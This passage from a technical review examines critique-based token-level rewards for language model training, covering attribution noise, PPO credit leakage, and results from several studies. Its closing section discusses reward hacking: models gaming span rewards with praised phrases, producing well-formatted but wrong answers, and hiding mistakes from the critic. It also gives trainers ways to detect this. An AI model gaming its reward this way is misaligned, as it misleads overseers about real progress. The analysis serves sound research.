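In the main experiment, feeding the text back changed the sign of 33.8% of the estimates, counting zero as a separate sign. Repeating the first procedure changed 15.1%, so even an exact repeat was unreliable for single tokens. Across six set-ups, feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points to the disagreement.

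Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative number. Complete reversals occurred in at most 6.2% of cases. The average error was close to zero, so averages over many tokens are largely reliable.

The selection of individual tokens varies from run to run. When Matteson selected every token with an estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the Jaccard overlap between selections from the saved state and from the re-fed text ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Repeating the saved-state procedure gave overlaps of 0.63 to 0.96. Using more continuations per token increased the overlap, from 0.68 with four to 0.90 with sixteen.

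A simple remedy for the numerical part of the problem is to use software that can perform the sums in the same order regardless of how it groups the work. With this setting, all three procedures gave identical results on 395 tokens. The setting does not remove the ordinary uncertainty from having only a few continuations, which would reappear with new random seeds.

### Predicting whether training will help

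A trainer may care more about whether the marks will improve the model than about whether each mark is faithful. Zou and colleagues looked for a measurement that could predict this without a full training run. They compared 16 kinds of extra context for three models on three sets of agent tasks.

The best predictor tested was the contrast at error steps, meaning how much more token probabilities drop at marked errors than at the same steps in other attempts. If the average drop is 0.6 at an error and 0.2 at the comparison steps, the contrast is 0.4. This contrast correlated positively with performance after training in all nine combinations of model and task.

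The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.10, almost no relationship, to 0.94. The total size of the change in probabilities was also a good predictor in eight combinations, but its correlation in the ninth was −0.84. When the candidate contexts included both successful and failed attempts, choosing by the contrast at errors beat choosing at random, while choosing by the total size did worse.

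On some tasks, how much a model improved with a context in view was a poor guide to how much it learned from training with that context. In one experiment, the researchers changed a household task so that finishing it revealed a key, and only the key counted towards success. With the key in its context, the model succeeded 98.1% of the time, but training with that context taught it nothing. A record of the full task that ended with a wrong key was less useful in context but much better for training.

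This is another reason to be cautious about repair tests that keep the critique in view. A critique that gives away the answer can raise the success rate without identifying the error, just as the key did.

The contrast is better evidence that the blame is useful than that it is faithful. A judge model marked the error steps, so the measure depends on marks that are only plausible. The contexts were also records of attempts and advice derived from them, not critiques of the response being scored. Trying the contrast on critiques before an expensive training run would be reasonable, but the correlations may not carry over.

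### A short checking procedure

The following checks begin with the cheapest and can stop as soon as one fails badly.

1. Check a sample of the right and wrong verdicts by hand, especially where many responses agree on an answer marked wrong.
2. Score right and wrong responses to the same questions. Calculate the AUC, and compare it with the AUC for length alone and for a context with no useful content. If the method uses only the scores near a quote, calculate the AUC from those scores.
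3. Have the critic object to a correct sentence in the same response. If the blame moves there just as strongly, the method depends entirely on the critic being right, so check the critic's quotes against errors that people have marked.
4. Take wrong responses and replay each one unchanged, to find out how often it succeeds without help. Then replace the blamed words in one copy and an equally substantial stretch at a similar depth in another, and let the model continue from each change. Give a fresh attempt the same number of tries.
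5. Keep the critique out of view during these continuations, and use replacements that don't reveal the final answer. Run one version twice to measure the noise, with software that keeps the order of calculation fixed if possible.
6. Compare the success rates over whole questions, not individual continuations, and give a confidence interval for the difference between changing the blamed words and changing the others.

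## Training a model on the blamed spans

After a method assigns a critique's blame to particular tokens, a training procedure has to turn those labels into advantages. This step can lose much of the labels' precision, because the usual algorithms also pass each reward to the tokens before it.

Rewarding parts of a response separately is an older idea. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards the model after each segment of text, such as a sentence, and uses separate reward models for different kinds of fault. To discourage toxic text, they rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the toxicity score of the text so far. Their rewards were numbers from trained models, whereas the methods below start from written feedback.

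### From labels to advantages

Wang and colleagues define the update for a response with token labels δ as a weighted sum,

$$g = \sum_t \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the model's parameters θ to make token y_t more likely. A label of +1 moves them in that direction, −1 moves them the opposite way, and 0 drops the token from the sum. With this formula alone, only labelled tokens would contribute to the update.

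The actual training uses PPO, whose advantages look ahead:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l} \,\big]$$

Here r is the token's label plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. V is the value estimate, the reward that PPO's second model predicts from that point on. The numbers γ and λ, each at most 1, reduce the weight of later rewards. PPO counts later rewards because an early choice can cause a late success or failure.

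To see what this does to blame, set every value estimate to zero, ignore the drift penalty, and let γλ be 0.95. A −1 then gives −0.95¹⁰, or −0.60, to a token ten places earlier. Within a span, the penalties add up. Half the faulty spans in the summaries had six tokens or fewer, and the first token of a six-token span gets

$$-(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^5) \approx -5.3$$

while the last gets −1. The longest faulty span had 22 tokens, and its first token would get −13.5. Blame therefore leaks backwards, and a fault weighs more when the critic quotes more words, whether or not it is more serious.

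In the train response, suppose the critic marks "1 hour 25 minutes" and "in time" as poor and "After the walk" as good. Counting each word, clock time and punctuation mark as one token, the same calculation gives:

| Token | Label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "95" | 0 | −2.43 |
| "1" | −1 | −2.83 |
| "25" | −1 | −0.98 |
| "15:35" | 0 | +1.47 |
| "After" | +1 | +1.62 |
| "15:55" | 0 | −1.76 |
| "in" | −1 | −1.95 |

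The number 95, which the model copied correctly from the question, gets more than twice as much blame as the mistake. The wrong time, 15:35, gets credit because a praised phrase follows it.

Good value estimates remove this bias on average. Suppose only "25" carries a penalty and the model writes it 60% of the time, so the value estimate before it is −0.6. With γ = 1, "25" then gets −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and in the other rollouts "35" gets +0.6. A token ten places earlier gets −0.24 in the first case and +0.36 in the second, and over many rollouts these cancel. The leak then only adds noise, provided the value model has learned to predict where the critic will object. Lowering λ also shrinks the leak, and dividing each span's penalty among its tokens can stop long quotes from dominating.

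Wang and colleagues also use this formula to argue that token-level feedback is nearly three times as effective at assigning credit to early tokens. They compare a reward 20 tokens before the end of a response with an equal reward on the last token. For the tokens before both, discounting multiplies the later reward by an extra 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the earlier reward counts 2.8 times as much.

That gain comes entirely from the discount. The factor is 1.2 when γλ is 0.99, and there is no gain when γλ is 1. The paper's table of training settings doesn't list γ or λ, and anyone worried about weak early credit could raise them.

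Putting the penalty on the blamed span instead of at the end of the response spares the tokens after the fault. With γλ = 1 and zero value estimates, a −1 at the end penalizes every token, while a −1 on "25" penalizes only "25" and the tokens before it, not the later words "After the walk".

### What Wang and colleagues gained

The table compares the models before reinforcement learning, after ordinary PPO, and after training on spans. The last column shows the version whose critic labels spans without first reasoning or writing a critique.

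| Task | Before | PPO | Spans | Spans, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Code (average accuracy, %) | 61.1 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval 2.0, %) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a human reference summary a new summary reproduces in the same order. It is a rough guide to quality, and GPT-4o, which was not trained on this dataset, scores only 0.203. A judge model also preferred the span-trained summaries to PPO's. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The code score averages two sets of Python problems and a stricter version of each, and most of the gain over PPO came from MBPP and its stricter version.

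The paper's text overstates two of these gains. It reports a 6.7-point ROUGE-L improvement over PPO on summaries, but its table shows 2.9 points; 6.7 is the gap to DPO. It also reports a 3.6-point gain on HumanEval+, the stricter version of HumanEval, but the table shows 61.6 against 61.0, a gain of 0.6.

PPO's reward model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, while the span critic learned from GPT-4o's detailed annotations. The better training data may explain part of the difference. But precise labels alone were not enough, since a third method that used GPT-4o's judgments of individual clauses or blocks of code did slightly worse than PPO on both summaries and code.

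To isolate the effect of location, Wang and colleagues would have needed to add up the same span labels and give the total at the end of the response. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, although their rewards came from preference data instead of critiques. One reward model scored every sentence. In one run, each token's advantage was the undiscounted sum of the rewards of all sentences ending at or after it, minus a drift penalty. The other run combined the weighted sentence rewards into a single score for the response. Location helped a little, as a judge preferred answers from the first run's model 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after a correction for length.

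An ablation on the summaries varied the labels:

| Labels | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| every token labelled separately | 0.196 |
| spans, full weight only for nouns and verbs | 0.237 |
| spans, weight falling from first token to last | 0.253 |
| spans from human feedback | 0.286 |
| spans from GPT-4o with reasoning | 0.291 |

Labelling every token left the model where it had been before reinforcement learning, while human feedback worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

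The two weighting schemes did worse than plain PPO, possibly because both reduce the total reward in a span. In a six-token span, the falling weights add up to 3.3 instead of 6. This makes the drift penalty larger relative to the reward, so the model may have learned less. The comparison would be fairer if every scheme gave a span the same total reward.

Training on spans is at least cheap once the critic exists. Each step took 9% to 11% longer than with PPO.

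### Token scores that made training worse

Nguyen and colleagues obtained the opposite result when they trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems. They added the score from the previous section, which had failed to separate right solutions from wrong ones, to an outcome reward in five ways and tested the models on the 2025 AIME.

At each position, the method scores every likely next token by d, this contrast between the helpful and wrong explanations. It then centres the scores by subtracting their average, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "25" and 0.4 to "35", with scores of +0.2 and +1.0. The average is 0.52, so the centred scores are −0.32 and +0.48. Centring turns the positive score for "25" into blame, which is right if an alternative scores better.

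Three of the five configurations then pass the centred score z through 0.5 tanh(z/0.5), which keeps it between −0.5 and +0.5, before adding it to the rollout's outcome advantage. Some versions also clip d to between −2 and +2 before centring, so that one extreme ratio cannot dominate the average. All five finally clip the combined advantage to between −1 and +1.

| Training | AIME 2025 accuracy |
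|---|---|
| outcome reward only | 64.2% |
| plus bounded score, reduced where the model is confident | 33.9% |
| plus bounded score, extreme ratios clipped | 27.5% |
| plus bounded score, both changes | 30.0% |
| plus clipped score and full correction for drift | 24.2% |
| plus clipped score and partial correction for drift | 25.0% |

The accuracies are averages over four attempts per problem, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the smallest gap is 30.4 points (95% confidence interval 17.9 to 42.9), so the choice of test problems is very unlikely to explain the harm.

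Centring helps explain the earlier finding that most of the weight fell on the most uncertain tenth of tokens, which came from a run without the reduction for confident tokens. The centred score of a token with probability p is (1 − p) times the difference between its score and the average score of the alternatives. For "25" in the example, that is 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.32. If the model had given "25" a probability of 0.98, the same difference would have produced only −0.016. The method therefore barely corrects confident mistakes and puts most of its weight where the model is undecided.

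Such a concentration could be useful, since a small push at an uncertain position changes what the model writes. It is harmful if the push has little to do with correctness. For example, the model may be undecided between "So" and "Therefore", and the two explanations may favour different wording.

The added term was also large. If four of eight rollouts were right, the outcome advantage in this study would be about +0.57 or −0.57, and the bounded score could add or subtract almost as much. In the three bounded versions, the added term could nearly cancel the outcome advantage but could not reverse its sign. By comparison, the paired rereading that Wu and colleagues used for agents added only a hundredth of the log-ratio.

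### A penalty confined to the error

Maniparambil and colleagues worked in a much narrower domain, keeping the outcome reward and adding a critique-based penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for 100 steps on 320 knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, each with four to eight islanders. GPT-5-mini wrote the critiques. They computed the penalty from the model's own negative log-ratios in the quoted sentence and the next 50 tokens, and gave it a weight of 3.

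On larger puzzles with nine to eleven islanders, GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding the critique term raised this by 5.5 points.

Pan and colleagues' method, which contrasts scores under correct and wrong solutions and needs no critique, gained 5.8 points over GRPO. Adding the critique term to that method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.6%, or to 59.3% when the model wrote its own critiques. The term evidently adds something the contrast lacks, although it improves this method less than it improves GRPO.

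The experiments were small, with 100 test puzzles of each larger size, and the results have no error bars. No run applied the same penalty to a random sentence, so the gain may not depend entirely on finding the right sentence. In the earlier tests, very little blame fell on the errors when a model could see a reference solution, yet the method without critiques improved accuracy just as much.

The researchers criticised only 16 to 18 of the 128 rollouts in each step, because they skipped any puzzle on which all eight rollouts failed. They tested that harder case in a pilot with four 16-person puzzles that the reasoning version of the model had never solved in 64 attempts. GRPO solved only one of them, by chance. Training with critiques solved two of the other three in a single run of 30 steps.

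The pilot penalized the error and gave an equal total of credit to the text before it. PPO does the reverse with a span label when its value estimates are poor. If "25" is the first mistake in the train response, "95 minutes is 1 hour" should be protected from the penalty, and crediting it explicitly does this without relying on a value model.

### Why the results differ

The evidence is against one plausible explanation, that an outcome reward keeps bad token scores from leading the model too far astray. All five failed configurations had an outcome reward, while Wang and colleagues trained on spans without one.

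Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, also left the outcome reward out of the loss. A judge model writes feedback on each response, and a teacher model predicts every token with and without that feedback. If the feedback changes a token's probability from p to q, its score is

$$S = \frac{q-p}{1-p}\ \text{ if } q \ge p, \qquad S = \frac{q-p}{p}\ \text{ if } q < p$$

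which is the share of the available distance that the probability moved. When "25" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, S is −0.92.

Log-ratios have no such limits, and they exaggerate small changes in unlikely tokens. Suppose feedback raises the right token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The log-ratios are 0.03 and 0.18, so the wrong token gets more credit. With S, the right token gets 0.60 and the wrong one 0.002. On the student's own rollouts, the advantage is proportional to S minus its average under the student's predictions, so no token can receive an extreme update.

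The trained models beat the untrained ones on every benchmark. For example, accuracy on a test of using software tools rose from 47.6% to 61.9%, and a robot planner's compliance with behavioural rules rose from 57.3% to 82.1%. The training data also included responses that the teacher wrote with access to the feedback, and these probably account for some of the improvement. The study did not include GRPO, which trains on an outcome reward, so it shows that feedback can train a model without such a reward, but not that feedback works better.

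| Experiment | Feedback | Tokens affected directly | Outcome reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | praised and criticised spans | about 30% in summaries | no | better than PPO |
| Nguyen and colleagues, mathematics | helpful and wrong explanations | potentially all | yes | far worse than outcome reward alone |
| Nguyen and colleagues, biology | the correct answer | potentially all | no | up 27–28 points on the untrained model |
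| Maniparambil and colleagues | quoted errors with reasons | quoted sentence and next 50 | yes | 5.5 points above GRPO |
| Moeini and colleagues | a judge's comments | potentially all | no | better than the untrained model |

Applying a score to every token doesn't always fail either, since it worked in biology and in the experiments by Moeini's team. The clearest difference between these successes and the failure on the AIME is how informative the score was. In biology, the score separated right responses from wrong ones well, while on the AIME it did no better than chance. Applying the score to fewer tokens therefore matters most when the score is unreliable, because it keeps thousands of meaningless values out of the update.

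The results also depend on the baseline. For summaries and open questions, the baseline reward was a trained model's estimate of what people prefer, which left room for improvement. In mathematics, a program could check each answer and the outcome reward alone already worked well, so a weak token score could improve results only slightly but could make them much worse.

The content of the feedback also differed, as the table shows. A direct test would repeat the AIME experiment with critiques that quote and explain an error, once applying the score to the whole response and once applying it only near the quote.

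### Wrong blame and missed blame

Wang and colleagues did not test their argument that wrong labels do more harm than missing ones, but two of their tasks allow a rough check. On code and open questions, reasoning made the critic's labels more precise but less complete. For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o blamed, the critic's precision and recall imply these numbers of right and wrong marks:

| Task | With reasoning: right, wrong | Without reasoning: right, wrong | Score after training, with and without |
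|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 71, 14 | 78, 26 | 66.1, 59.2 |
| Open questions | 22, 26 | 35, 53 | 34.7, 28.6 |

The critic without reasoning trained the worse model in both cases, though it would be expected to train the better one if wrong marks did no harm. Suppose each right mark helps by one unit and each wrong mark hurts by c units. The critic with reasoning then trains the better model only if c is above 0.56 on code and 0.49 on open questions, so a wrong mark cancels at least about half the benefit of a right one.

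This estimate is crude because it ignores the praised spans and treats GPT-4o as always correct. The harm may be much greater on code, where training without reasoning left the model below its starting accuracy of 61.1%. This is plausible because one wrong token can break a program.

A wrong mark also does more harm when the critic repeats it consistently. If the critic blames "15:35" every time it follows "1 hour 25 minutes", the model steadily learns to avoid a correct addition. The updates largely cancel when the critic blames a phrase such as "After the walk" in some responses and praises it in others.

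Another result from Qiu and colleagues suggests that unreliable local rewards can be worse than none. They used a reward model trained only on complete responses to score unfinished ones, and rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the score. A judge preferred their main method to this approach 76.5% of the time, but to ordinary training with a single final reward only 58.5% of the time.

Errors that the critic misses also do harm when training has no outcome reward. The false time 15:35 in the first table had no label, and it gained credit from the praise that followed. If the labels had been added on top of GRPO, every token of a wrong response would at least have shared the ordinary penalty. An outcome reward therefore makes the critic's omissions less harmful, though it did not protect the AIME runs from a bad score.

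### When the model learns to please the critic

Span rewards give a model new ways to score well without improving. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the labels of a response add up to the number of praised tokens minus the number of criticised ones. A praised span in the summaries could be as long as 27 tokens, while a wrong digit may occupy only one. A model could therefore gain more from adding a long phrase that the critic often praises than from correcting a number. A fault also goes unpenalised if the critic misquotes it and the program cannot find the quote.

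The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained with token scores come closest to showing such behaviour. They gave a complete, properly boxed final answer in 94% to 98% of cases, compared with 77% for training with the outcome reward alone. But at most 36% of those boxed answers were right, compared with about 84% for the model that outperformed them.

The helpful explanations often contained formatting advice, so the scores may have rewarded the look of a finished solution. The study did not establish that this caused the models to stop reasoning too early, and there may have been another reason. Someone who monitored only the share of completed answers would have thought training was going well.

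The critique term for the logic puzzles leaves less room for this. It applies only to wrong solutions and can only lower the reward, so a model cannot gain reward from a favorable critique. The surest way to avoid the penalty is to solve the puzzle. A model could still learn to make its mistakes harder to find, but GRPO would still apply its ordinary penalty for a wrong answer.

Trainers can watch for such problems by tracking the total span reward and a measure the critic does not influence, such as the results of hidden tests. If the reward rises while the other measure stalls or falls, the model is probably learning the critic's habits. The number and length of praised spans are also worth recording, as is performance on unrelated tasks. In one set of runs by Moeini and colleagues, stronger feedback weighting raised accuracy on the tool-use test from 51.1% to 57.7%, but at every strength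 the models scored lower on science questions than before training.
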